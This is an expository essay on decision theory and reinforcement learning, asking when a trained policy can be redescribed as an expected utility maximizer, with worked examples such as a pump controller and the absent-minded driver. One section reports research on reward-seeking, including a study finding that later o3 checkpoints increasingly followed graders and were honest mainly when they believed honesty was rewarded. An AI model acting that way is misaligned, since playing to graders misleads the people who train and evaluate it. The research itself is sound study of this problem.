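# When a trained policy can be redescribed as an action-level expected utility maximizer

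## Policies, actions and two kinds of optimization

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score applies to the system's behaviour as a whole. People who want to predict what the trained system will do usually focus instead on its individual actions. They assume that it has desires and beliefs, and that at each moment it takes the action that, given its beliefs, best satisfies its desires. In economics and decision theory, such a system is called an expected utility maximizer. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

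In the textbook case, the action-level description follows from the policy-level one. In other cases, the action-level description may require attributing systematically wrong beliefs to the policy. If we can choose any utility function, that description can fit any behaviour, which makes it worthless.

### A pump with four policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for the next state $s'$, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The states and the transition probabilities (the "dynamics") make up the environment. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has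 observed. The agent sees the state in a fully observed environment, but only signals that depend on the state in a partly observed one. In the partly observed case, its policy may use its whole history, which is everything it has seen and done so far.

Take a pump that is either sound or worn. At each step a controller runs it or repairs it. Running a sound pump earns 4 and leaves it sound with probability ½, worn otherwise. Running a worn pump earns 0 and leaves it worn. A repair earns −1 and always leaves a sound pump. The discount factor $\gamma$ is ½, which is absurdly impatient but keeps the numbers clean. The expected return of a policy is

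$$J(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and $V_\pi(s)$ is the same sum counted from state $s$. For the policy "run if sound, repair if worn" this gives two equations, $V(\text{sound}) = 4 + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 V(\text{sound}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{worn})\big)$ and $V(\text{worn}) = -1 + \tfrac12 V(\text{sound})$, with the solution 6 and 2. A controller that sees the state and does not randomize has four policies to choose from:

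| Policy | Return from a sound pump | Return from a worn pump |
|---|---|---|
| Run if sound, repair if worn | 6 | 2 |
| Always run | 5.33 | 0 |
| Always repair | −2 | −2 |
| Repair if sound, run if worn | −2 | 0 |

The policy-level optimum is the policy with the highest $J$, chosen by comparing whole policies before anything happens. Here it is the policy in the first row. As *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) notes, any multi-step problem can be treated this way by having the agent choose a single policy at the beginning and then keep to it.

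An action-level maximizer never compares policies. At each decision it takes an action with the highest expected utility under its current beliefs, and it treats the rest of its own policy as fixed. The number it needs is the action value

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_\pi(s'),$$

the return from taking $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards. Under the first policy in the table, running a sound pump is worth 6 and repairing it 2; with a worn pump, repairing is worth 2 and running 1. No single change helps, so this controller is an action-level maximizer too. The controller that always runs is not. With a worn pump, running is worth 0 to it, while one repair followed by a return to its old habits would bring −1 + ½ · 5.33, about 1.67.

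### Why the two coincide when the agent sees or remembers everything

That the same policy passed both tests is no accident. The mathematician Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that the best achievable value from each state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

If no single change of action helps a policy $\pi$ in any state, then $V_\pi$ satisfies this equation. The equation has only one solution because, as Rawat and Rust recall, its right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different value functions brings them closer together. So $V_\pi$ is the best achievable value and $\pi$ is a best policy from every state. Conversely, if a single change helps in some state, then making that change every time the state comes up helps at least as much, so $\pi$ was not the best policy from that state.

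Now suppose the controller cannot observe the state. It is given that the pump starts sound and has a record of its own actions, but it receives no readings and does not observe the rewards. Each run halves the probability that the pump is still sound. The best whole plan is to run three times and then repair, which returns 5.47, compared with 5.43 for repairing after two runs and 5.42 after four. An action-level maximizer with ordinary probabilities follows the same plan. After two runs, it assigns probability ¼ to the pump being sound, and running is worth 1.87 against 1.73 for repairing. After a third run, the probability is ⅛ and running is worth only 1.37, so it repairs.

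The general argument takes a few lines. Let $h$ be a history of length $t$, and let $P_\pi(h)$ be the probability that $\pi$ leads to it. Switching the action at $h$ from $a$ to $a'$ changes the score of the whole policy by

$$\gamma^t\, P_\pi(h)\,\big[Q_\pi(h,a') - Q_\pi(h,a)\big].$$

This holds because a complete history occurs at most once in a run, so the switch affects no other decision, and because the chance of reaching $h$ depends only on earlier choices. If $\pi$ has the highest score, the bracket cannot be positive at any history that $\pi$ reaches. The beliefs in $Q_\pi$ are ordinary Bayesian posteriors. The joint probability of a hidden state and a history is a product of factors from the environment and factors from the policy. The policy's factors are the same for every hidden state, so they cancel in Bayes' rule.

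So a policy that is optimal as a whole also acts as an action-level maximizer at every history it actually reaches. The converse can fail. Suppose an agent can stop and collect 1, or continue to a second choice between 0 and 10. Its policy is to stop, and to take the 0 if it ever reaches the second choice. Stopping is the right action given what it would do next, yet the policy scores 1 when 10 was available. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) exclude such cases by calling a policy optimal only if it is best from every attainable history, including those the policy itself never produces. They prove that, when the number of steps is finite and a reward function expresses the goal, a policy is optimal in this sense exactly when it satisfies Bellman's equation at every attainable history. The result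 allows the environment to be partly observed and each new observation to depend on the entire past. Their example is a language model in conversation, where the user's messages are the observations, the replies are the actions and the conversation so far is the history. Training from a fixed set of starting points only requires the policy to be optimal from those points, and it doesn't reward or penalize behavior in histories that never come up.

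An action-level maximizer has no reason to randomize except between actions that tie. Rawat and Rust note that a randomizing policy therefore cannot be optimal in general, although most policies estimated from data do randomize. Economists account for this randomness by assuming that the agent sees something the observer does not.

Everything above also assumes that $h$ is a complete history. If the controller could not tell its first run from its third, a single choice would apply to both, and the best policy might no longer look best when the controller evaluates a single decision. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether changing an agent's beliefs about where it is can bring its individual decisions back in line with the best policy. CDT is causal decision theory, the standard theory of choosing acts by their effects.

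### Any policy fits some utility function

A redescription of a policy consists of a utility function and a world model under which an action-level maximizer could act exactly as the policy does. The world model is a set of probabilities for states and for the results of actions. With no further conditions, every policy has a redescription, and the proof is very short.

For any deterministic policy $\pi$, we can define a utility function that gives a run 1 if every action in it is the one $\pi$ prescribes, and 0 otherwise. If the agent has followed $\pi$ so far, the prescribed action leads to 1 and every other action leads to 0. Once it has deviated, every action leads to 0, so all actions are equally good. So $\pi$ takes a best action at every history, whatever the world model. If $\pi$ randomizes, we can give 1 to every run in which each action has positive probability under $\pi$, and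 the actions $\pi$ might take then tie. We make one deviation reduce the whole run's utility to 0 because, if each matching step added 1 instead, an agent might deviate once to prolong the run and collect more matches later.

A constant reward makes the redescription even easier, because every action is best when all actions score the same. Grace (2021) illustrates the general point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. If it gets a utility of 1 for doing whatever it does, it maximizes utility perfectly.

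Saying that a system maximizes some expected utility therefore tells us nothing about it unless we restrict the utility function, the world model or both. The pump example shows what the common restrictions add to this claim.

The first restriction is that utility may depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. For the pump, this means utility depends only on whether it is sound or worn. If the utility function isn't constant, the agent either prefers a sound pump and always repairs it, or prefers a worn pump and always runs it. Only two of the four policies remain. The sensible policy in the first row is excluded because utility no longer depends on output or repair costs, so this restriction can easily be too strict.

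A weaker restriction lets the reward depend only on the current state and action. This excludes little, because a reward of 1 for the prescribed action still fits any policy that depends only on the current state. A controller that runs a sound pump on some visits to that state and repairs it on others is harder to fit, because the two actions would have to tie in expected utility.

Only two of the four policies qualified when the redescription had to use the true dynamics. Without that requirement, all four qualify, even with a utility that depends only on the pump's condition. For example, the policy in the first row fits an agent that wants a sound pump and believes that running keeps a sound pump sound while repairing wears it out. These beliefs are false, and such a difference between the world model and the true probabilities is called a distortion. Redescriptions are interesting largely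 because they show which distortions a given policy requires.

Demanding one utility across many situations is, I think it fair to say, where most of the content comes from.

Suppose a repair succeeds with probability $p$. An agent with the original rewards stops repairing once $p$ falls below ⅜, because half of 5.33 times $p$ is then less than the repair penalty of 1. An agent that gets its utility from following the first row keeps repairing at any $p$, so the two agents behave identically at $p = 1$ but differently below ⅜.

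The remaining restriction is that the utility be simple. For a complicated policy, the utility "1 for doing what the policy does" takes as long to write down as the policy itself, so it saves no work and predicts nothing new. But a utility that rewards twitching is also simple, and a constant reward is the simplest of all, so simplicity only helps if the utility must also favour the policy over its rivals. Simplicity also doesn't single out one candidate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that pursuing reward is a natural guess about a trained system because it is a simple goal, and that the same reasons support several similar goals.

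Training often imposes some of these restrictions in practice, because most scores depend on results and a controller that kept taking pointless actions would score badly. These restrictions come from how people train controllers, not from the mathematics of expected utility.

### Training reward, attributed utility and goals inside the system

The reward that the training algorithm used, the utility that an observer assigns in a redescription, and any goals the system itself represents are different things. We therefore can't conclude that a system maximizes X just because its developers rewarded X.

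The controller that always runs shows how the training reward can differ from the utility in a redescription. Suppose that training started from a controller that never tried a repair. An algorithm that can only strengthen actions the controller has taken will never discover what repairs are worth, so the controller will keep running. The training reward for a repair was −1, and under that reward and the true dynamics, always running is a mistake. The training reward can therefore serve as the utility only if the world model departs from the true dynamics. The controller may contain nothing but a fixed "run" signal, but it can still be redescribed as maximizing expected utility. One redescription keeps the true dynamics and sets the reward for a repair at −3. Another keeps the training reward and attributes to the controller the belief that only a quarter of repairs on worn pumps work.

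Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues for a general version of this separation. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, rather than giving the network a goal. A robot that earns reward for binning trash is probably processing trash at the time, so its trash-related computations grow stronger. Thoughts about the reward button do not, because the robot had none. Turner concludes that such systems will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that reward is not a kind of utility function.

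The essay answers two obvious objections. The first is based on theorems showing that reinforcement learning converges to an optimal policy, but these theorems require the system to explore far more than any real one could survive. The second is that training selects for high reward. It does, but it selects equally for everything that goes along with high reward in training, such as reaching the place where the reward is.

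In the discussion below the essay, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system that understands the world well will score higher if it picks actions because it expects them to lead to reward than if it tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should eventually favour the first approach. Steven Byrnes wanted to soften "won't" to "won't necessarily", and pointed out that an agent that already cares about the task may avoid experiences that would teach it to care about reward. Christiano thought this could work only if reward and task completion never diverged in training. Chris van Merwijk saw little new in the second conclusion because, he argued, calling the reward an "objective" doesn't change how it acts on the network.

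Van Merwijk seems right about the word, but the distinction still matters for redescriptions. If training reaches the optimum and the agent remembers everything, Bellman's argument guarantees that the training reward, combined with true beliefs, is *a* utility function that fits the policy in every situation the policy reaches. The argument doesn't establish that this is the only such function, or that the system represents it. Turner's first conclusion is an empirical forecast, and more recent evidence casts some doubt on it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders reward one style of Python code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's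 leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other set reverses these preferences. The gap between the two copies' behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader, and it tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gap stayed small when the documents contrasted two authorities other than the grader. In two further tests, the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early one's on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

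Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for itself from one that wants it as a means to something else, so their work does not refute Turner's claim about valuing reward "for its own sake". But a language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it already has thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner acknowledges in the essay that he had not analysed that case.

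The experiment also shows how to give a redescription empirical content, by changing a belief and checking whether the actions follow. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly treats motivations as a model of a system's inputs and outputs, without making claims about mechanisms. It describes several motivations that training would favour equally: wanting reward, wanting a distant goal that high reward helps achieve, or having a patchwork of narrow habits that together score well. Its follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

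For any trained policy, one can ask whether a redescription exists under stated restrictions, and how far its world model has to depart from the truth. One can also ask whether the redescription is unique or quite different pairs of utility and beliefs fit equally well, and whether it predicts what the system does when circumstances change. The controller that always runs, for example, has at least two redescriptions. In one it doubts that repairs work, and in the other it assigns them low utility. After it sees a hundred successful repairs, the first redescription implies that it should start making them. The second implies that it will carry on as before, which is what the wire will do.

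## Policies without memory: when the best policy also picks the best action

The argument about agents that remember everything relied on each complete history occurring at most once in a run. It does not apply when an agent cannot tell two of its situations apart, because one entry in its policy covers both.

Game theorists call this imperfect recall, and software often has it by design. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a driving assistant that may not store information about the driver, and programs that run as many copies, none of which has access to the others' observations.

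The best policy for an agent without memory still passes the action-level test if the agent can randomize and its beliefs about where it is follow a particular rule, but many bad policies pass the test too.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver faces two exits that look alike and, at either one, cannot remember whether they have already passed one. In *absent minded driver dilemma*, the payoffs are 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for never leaving.

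The driver's whole policy is one number, the probability $p$ of continuing. Its expected utility is

$$U(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = \tfrac23$, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing earns 1 and always exiting earns 0, so randomizing helps, which it never does for an agent with a full memory. A driver who could remember would continue once, then exit, and earn 4. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, call the ratio between the two scores the value of recall. It is 3 here, and they show that in general it has no upper limit.

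Over three trips, a driver following the best policy visits the first exit three times and the second twice, on average. Suppose the driver's beliefs at an exit match those proportions, with probability 3/5 for the first exit and 2/5 for the second. Leaving is then worth $\tfrac35\cdot 0 + \tfrac25\cdot 4 = \tfrac85$. Continuing from the first exit leads to the second, where the driver leaves a third of the time, so it is worth $\tfrac13\cdot 4 + \tfrac23\cdot 1 = 2$. Continuing from the second is worth 1. On average, continuing is worth $\tfrac35\cdot 2 + \tfrac25\cdot 1 = \tfrac85$, the same as leaving.

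Both actions tie, so an action-level maximizer with these beliefs may continue with probability 2/3. It may equally well leave every time, since the utilities don't favour the mixture. Consistency singles out 2/3, because the beliefs 3/5 and 2/5 are correct only for a driver who continues with that probability, and no other value of $p$ produces a tie.

If the driver assigns probability $q$ to being at the first exit, leaving is worth $4(1-q)$ and continuing is worth $1+q$. These are equal only at $q = \tfrac35$, so a redescription of the best policy that keeps the payoffs and the road as they are must use this belief.

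(The 8/5 is more than the 4/3 that the policy earns because every trip that pays anything passes both exits. Such trips count twice when one averages over visits.)

If the driver can't randomize, neither available policy passes the test. The best deterministic policy is to always continue. A driver who follows it visits both exits equally often and should assign probability ½ to being at each, but then leaving is worth 2 and continuing only 1. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the driver now wants to abandon the plan, despite having learned nothing and wanting the same things as before. The other deterministic policy is to always leave. A driver who follows it must be at the first exit, where continuing is better.

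Economists disagreed about how much this matters. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argued that planning and acting involve different considerations but that no paradox arises. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that they had aimed to expose problems in the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall. For drivers who can randomize, the arithmetic above supports Aumann, Hart and Perry, because a driver who planned to continue with probability 2/3 has no reason to change that plan on reaching an exit.

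### Beliefs weighted by visits

The rule behind the 3/5 is generalized thirding. Let $F_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of times that a run under policy $\pi$ passes through state $s$. On seeing observation $o$, the agent's belief in a state $s$ that produces $o$ is

$$b_\pi(s|o) = \frac{F_\pi(s)}{\sum_{s'} F_\pi(s')},$$

where the sum covers all states that produce $o$. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter tosses a coin and wakes a sleeper once after heads and twice after tails, erasing the memory of each awakening. Thirders say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of awakenings follow heads. Halvers say ½, because she always knew that she would wake at least once. Philosophers also call the thirders' rule the self-indication assumption.

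Whether these beliefs count as distorted is debatable. They are accurate if we sample visits, because three in every five exits that such drivers meet are first exits. Sampling trips calls for different numbers. What the beliefs imply for forecasts in new situations is a separate question.

Jessica Taylor proved that, with these beliefs, the driver's case generalizes to environments where the agent's action depends only on its current observation. *CDT=EDT=UDT* summarizes the result. Let $\pi$ be the policy-level optimum among all policies, including randomized ones. Then at every observation that can occur under $\pi$, each action that $\pi$ might take has the highest expected utility, given the beliefs $b_\pi$ and holding the rest of $\pi$ fixed.

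To see why, suppose that $\pi$ sometimes takes action $a$ at observation $o$, and move a small probability $\varepsilon$ from $a$ to another action $a'$. The score changes by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{s} F_\pi(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,a') - Q_\pi(s,a)\big] + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

where the sum again covers the states that produce $o$. Runs in which the change takes effect once contribute the first term. Runs in which it takes effect twice or more have a probability of order $\varepsilon^2$. Dividing the sum by the total number of visits to $o$ gives the difference in expected utility between $a'$ and $a$ under $b_\pi$. If $a'$ were better, a small enough $\varepsilon$ would raise the score, and $\pi$ would not have been the best policy. (If the score discounts later rewards, a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit.)

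The argument from complete histories had no $\varepsilon^2$ term, so one could switch the action completely. Here the switch has to be small. If the driver who always continues shifts a probability $\varepsilon$ to leaving, the score becomes $1 + 2\varepsilon - 3\varepsilon^2$, but the action-level test measures only the $2\varepsilon$ term. A shift of 1/3 raises the score to 4/3, while a complete switch, the only one available to a driver who can't randomize, lowers it to 0.

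Piccione and Rubinstein took the central step before Taylor, in the paper that introduced the driver. They call generalized thirding "consistency".

### Poor policies that pass

The best policy passes, so at least one policy always does, though passing guarantees little about a policy's score. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends this existence result to finite games with several forgetful players.

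*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple game with two observations. An agent goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses left or right again at a decision it can recognize as the later one. The payoff is 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 for a mismatch. An agent that always goes left passes the test. At the first decision it expects to go left later, and at the later decision it correctly believes that it went left before, so at both decisions left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. It would still pass if the payoff for going right twice were a million. An agent that goes right with probability 1/3 at both decisions also passes, because every action is then worth 2/3, but its expected payoff is only 2/3.

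The converse can fail even with a single observation. A commenter on *CDT=EDT=UDT* changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for never leaving. The driver should obviously never leave. But a driver who always leaves is certainly at the first exit, and continuing once would lead to the second exit and a payoff of 0, so leaving is the better action. The commenter thought this reasoning "obviously crazy". With these payoffs, continuing with probability $p$ has expected utility $1 - p + 2p^2$, so a driver who continues with probability ¼ also passes the test, even though that policy earns 7/8, the lowest score available.

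Mistaken beliefs are not to blame for these failures. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, makes this plain with a game that involves no coin toss. A sleeper wakes on three days, with no memory of the others, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, 0 for twice and 100 for three times. Everyone agrees that she should think each day equally likely. If she presses Left on the other days, pressing Right today gains her 100, and if she presses Right on the other days, it also gains her 100. So she presses Right every time and collects 100, when pressing Left every time would have brought 200. (With randomization, she does best to press Right about 15% of the time, for about 221, and that policy passes too.)

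The problem is coordination between decisions, and Conitzer also shows when it disappears. A game is additive if actions affect neither the number of later decisions nor what the agent will observe at them, and if the payoffs from separate decisions add up. In additive games, a causal decision theorist who uses thirding always gets the highest expected total, while one who uses halving sometimes doesn't.

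### What gradient training guarantees

Training rarely finds the best policy, so a theorem about best policies may be of limited use on its own. Tewolde and colleagues largely address this limitation by characterizing all the memoryless policies that pass the action-level test with generalized thirding. The expected utility of a memoryless policy is a polynomial in its action probabilities, as $4p - 3p^2$ was for the driver. They prove that the policies that pass the test are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of this polynomial.

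A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point is one where no small step within the constraints improves the score to first order. The constraints here are that probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to 1. So at each observation, the partial derivative of the score with respect to an action's probability must be the same for all actions in use and no higher for any unused action. The proof uses the fact that this derivative equals the expected number of visits to the observation times the action's expected utility there under generalized thirding. If the driver's policy continues with probability $c$ and leaves with probability $e$, the score is $4ce + c^2$. At the best policy both derivatives are 8/3, which is 5/3 expected visits times an expected utility of 8/5.

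Gradient ascent moves the policy in the direction that most increases the score. If it adjusts every action probability separately, it stops only at KKT points. A memoryless policy at such a point can be redescribed as an action-level expected utility maximizer with the training score as its utility, the true dynamics and visit-weighted beliefs, even if training didn't find the optimum. I think this is the most useful result in the area because it covers mediocre policies as well as good ones.

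Some of these points aren't even local optima. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent gets a payoff of 5 only if it departs from its policy twice in the same run, once with each of two actions. Departing only once gains nothing, so the policy passes the action-level test, even though a policy that mixed in a little of both actions would score higher.

Real training also stops near a resting point, never exactly on one, so the policy can still choose actions much worse than the alternatives at observations it seldom meets. The gradient multiplies an action's advantage by the number of visits to the observation. If an observation turns up in one run in a million and the policy's action there is worse than an alternative by 1,000, the slope is only 0.001. Tewolde and colleagues met the same difficulty in their proofs and had to restrict one result to games where nonzero visit frequencies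 stay above a known minimum.

Computational complexity gives another reason to care about policies that merely pass the test. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given score is NP-hard, even when the agent has only one observation, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. Finding a policy that passes the test is easier. At very high precision, this problem is complete for CLS, a class of problems that continuous local search always solves eventually, though possibly after very many steps. Tewolde and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that at coarse precision it takes only polynomial time. Deciding whether any passing policy reaches a given score is also NP-hard.

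In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum when it finishes, finished on 28% of them, all of them small. Projected gradient descent reached a KKT point on 72%. A variant of regret matching reached one on 90%, and usually faster. Regret matching keeps a running tally of how much better each action would have done and favours actions with high tallies. The variant also matched the best score that any of the eight algorithms found on about 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent.

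Passing policies often score well, but their scores have to be checked. On the problems whose results the researchers list in full, the local methods found the true optimum every time Gurobi ran long enough to establish it. On one larger random problem, however, Gurobi had reached 0.69 when time ran out, and gradient descent was at 0.55. The researchers also constructed a problem on which both gradient descent and regret matching end at an arbitrarily bad KKT point.

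### Shared parameters

So far each observation has had action probabilities of its own. A neural network computes all of them from the same parameters $\theta$, and training can only adjust those. The chain rule turns the identity above into the policy gradient theorem:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_o F_\pi(o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a|o)}{\partial \theta_k}\, \bar Q_\pi(o,a).$$

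Here $F_\pi(o)$ is the expected number of visits to observation $o$, and $\bar Q_\pi(o,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ there under generalized thirding. When each observation has its own parameters, each term of the outer sum must satisfy the resting condition. When observations share parameters, only the total must satisfy it, so a mistake at one observation can offset a gain at another.

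Suppose an agent has two possible observations, A and B, and a single network parameter sets its probability of going right at both. In ten visits, the agent sees A nine times and B once. Going right is better by 1 at A and worse by 5 at B. The total effect of going right more often is $9\cdot 1 - 1\cdot 5 = 4$, so training raises the parameter until the agent always goes right. This is a mistake at B that further training will never correct.

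The policy can still be redescribed using the original utility, but the redescription needs a false belief. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.9 *even when looking at B* expects to gain $0.9\cdot 1 - 0.1\cdot 5 = 0.4$ from going right. If the network's input clearly shows which observation it is, this belief is a distortion in the full sense, and it comes from the architecture. Larger networks share parameters in more complicated ways. A parameter may make going right more probable at A and less probable at B, in which case merging the two observations into one belief may not account for the policy at all.

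Networks usually produce their probabilities through a softmax function, which flattens out as a probability nears 0 or 1, so training can stall there whether or not the policy passes the test. For the original driver, the slope with respect to the softmax parameter is $p(1-p)(4-6p)$. At $p = 0.001$ that is about 0.004, even though continuing is worth almost 4 more than leaving.

### The evidential alternative

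Causal decision theory considers each choice on its own, whereas evidential decision theory treats it as evidence of what the agent does whenever it meets the same observation, since the same policy produces each choice. The matching rule for forming beliefs is generalized double halving. The agent first takes the probability of each complete run, given that the observation occurs in it at least once, and then divides that probability evenly among the occurrences of the observation in that run.

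The driver reaches an exit on every trip, so conditioning on reaching one at least once changes nothing. Each trip keeps its ordinary probability, and dividing that probability between two visits has no effect because the choice applies to both. The expected utility of continuing with probability $p$ is therefore $4p - 3p^2$, the same as before the trip. The evidential driver picks $p = \tfrac23$ because it is strictly better than any other value, whereas the causal driver is only indifferent.

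The decision theory and the belief rule in each pairing have to match. Under double halving, a driver following the best policy assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. A causal driver with this belief would value continuing at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, so would always continue. An evidential driver who used thirding would weight each trip by the number of exits visited, continue with probability about 0.53 and earn about 1.28 on average.

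Tewolde and colleagues explain that a policy passes the evidential test exactly when its action probabilities at each observation are the best possible given those at all the others. The best policy always passes, and any policy that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. When there is only one observation, only the best policy passes, so the driver who wrongly takes the first exit for a payoff of 1 fails. The agent that always goes left still passes, because it can do better only by changing its actions at two different observations together. Berker and colleagues note that the causal and evidential tests coincide if no observation can recur within a run.

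The stricter, evidential test is harder to apply than the causal test because it requires searching through all mixtures instead of just comparing single actions, and Tewolde and colleagues know of no simple way to do this. An evidential agent isn't an action-level maximizer as defined here, because it does not hold the rest of its policy fixed. It is closer to an agent that optimizes its policy one observation at a time.

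Another 2015 paper by Conitzer shows that the evidential pairing can be vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. This can happen if a choice counts as evidence about choices at *different* observations that are alike in every relevant way.

Suppose a fair coin is tossed while an agent sleeps. After heads, the agent wakes once, in a red or a blue room at random. After tails, it wakes twice, once in each room, without remembering the other awakening. At each awakening, it is offered a bet that wins 1 if the coin fell tails and loses 3 if it fell heads. An agent in a red room gives tails a probability of 2/3, because it always wakes in a red room at some point after tails, but only half the time after heads. If it also reasons that accepting in red means accepting in blue, it expects to gain $\tfrac23\cdot 2 - \tfrac13\cdot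 3 = \tfrac13$ and accepts. But the policy of accepting loses 0.5 on average. If the agent also takes a fair bet before the toss that wins 2.5 on heads and loses 2.5 on tails, it ends up 0.5 poorer however the coin lands.

An agent that treats its choice as evidence only about red rooms expects $\tfrac23\cdot 1 - \tfrac13\cdot 3 = -\tfrac13$ and rightly refuses. So double halving works if the agent treats its choice as evidence only about cases with the same observation, but it is hard to see why a consistent evidential agent would do that.

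### Counterfactual mugging

Taylor's theorem assumes that the policy affects the world only through the actions it produces. Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in decision theory, violates this assumption under one reading and satisfies it under another. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for 100. After heads, it gives the agent 10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The policy of paying is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 10{,}000 - \tfrac12\cdot 100 = 4{,}950$, and refusing is worth nothing.

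Suppose first that the predictor works out the agent's answer by studying its code. The agent is then asked to pay only after tails, so visit-weighted beliefs make tails certain. Under those beliefs, paying costs 100 and brings nothing, so the best policy, which is to pay, fails the action-level test. Randomizing doesn't help, because the 10,000 depends directly on the policy and no action the agent takes at any visit brings it about.

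Now suppose that after heads the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, shows it the same request, and pays out if the copy agrees. The request now occurs once after heads and once after tails, so the agent should give each a probability of ½. Paying is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 10{,}000 + \tfrac12\cdot(-100) = 4{,}950$, and the best policy passes with beliefs that are true. *CDT=EDT=UDT* handles a similar puzzle, with a predictor and transparent boxes, in this way, and observes that the agent has to doubt what it plainly sees. (Its author no longer endorses the general direction of the essay, but stands by most of the specific observations.)

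If no copy exists but the agent pays anyway, we can redescribe it as an expected utility maximizer only by changing the beliefs or the utility we attribute to it. We can attribute a false belief that it may be inside a simulation, and any probability above 1/101 makes paying worthwhile. Or we can keep its belief that the coin landed tails and say that it cares about being the kind of agent that pays, or about money in a world where the coin landed the other way. If the agent saw convincing proof that nobody runs simulations, it should stop paying under the false-belief redescription but keep paying under the changed utility.

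### When the environment reacts to the policy

Environments that react to a policy are common, even though predictors sound fanciful. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Once people know that these cars always brake, some will cut them off, so the outcome of careful driving depends on how careful the cars are in general.

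Their model case is a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor fills a closed box with 10 with probability $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent's policy takes only the closed box. An open box always holds 5. Under any policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking only the closed box. Yet a policy's expected reward is $5 + 5p$, so the best policy always takes only the closed box.

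Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the resulting policy is ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is a best action given that the agent has this policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 even though 10 was available. The learner becomes an action-level maximizer with the true rewards and accurate beliefs, but its policy is the worst possible. If it stops exploring early enough, it may settle on taking one box because it never finds out that taking both would earn more.

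Ratifiable policies can also be optimal. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities the agent's policy is more likely to choose, and the agent earns 10 for being in the other one. Choosing a city by a fair coin toss is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that almost always takes its favourite action and occasionally explores never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which learners of another common type almost surely fail to converge, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose moves with the same probabilities as the learner, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. The learners kept cycling among the three moves. An observer could redescribe such a learner at any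 moment, but would soon need a different redescription.

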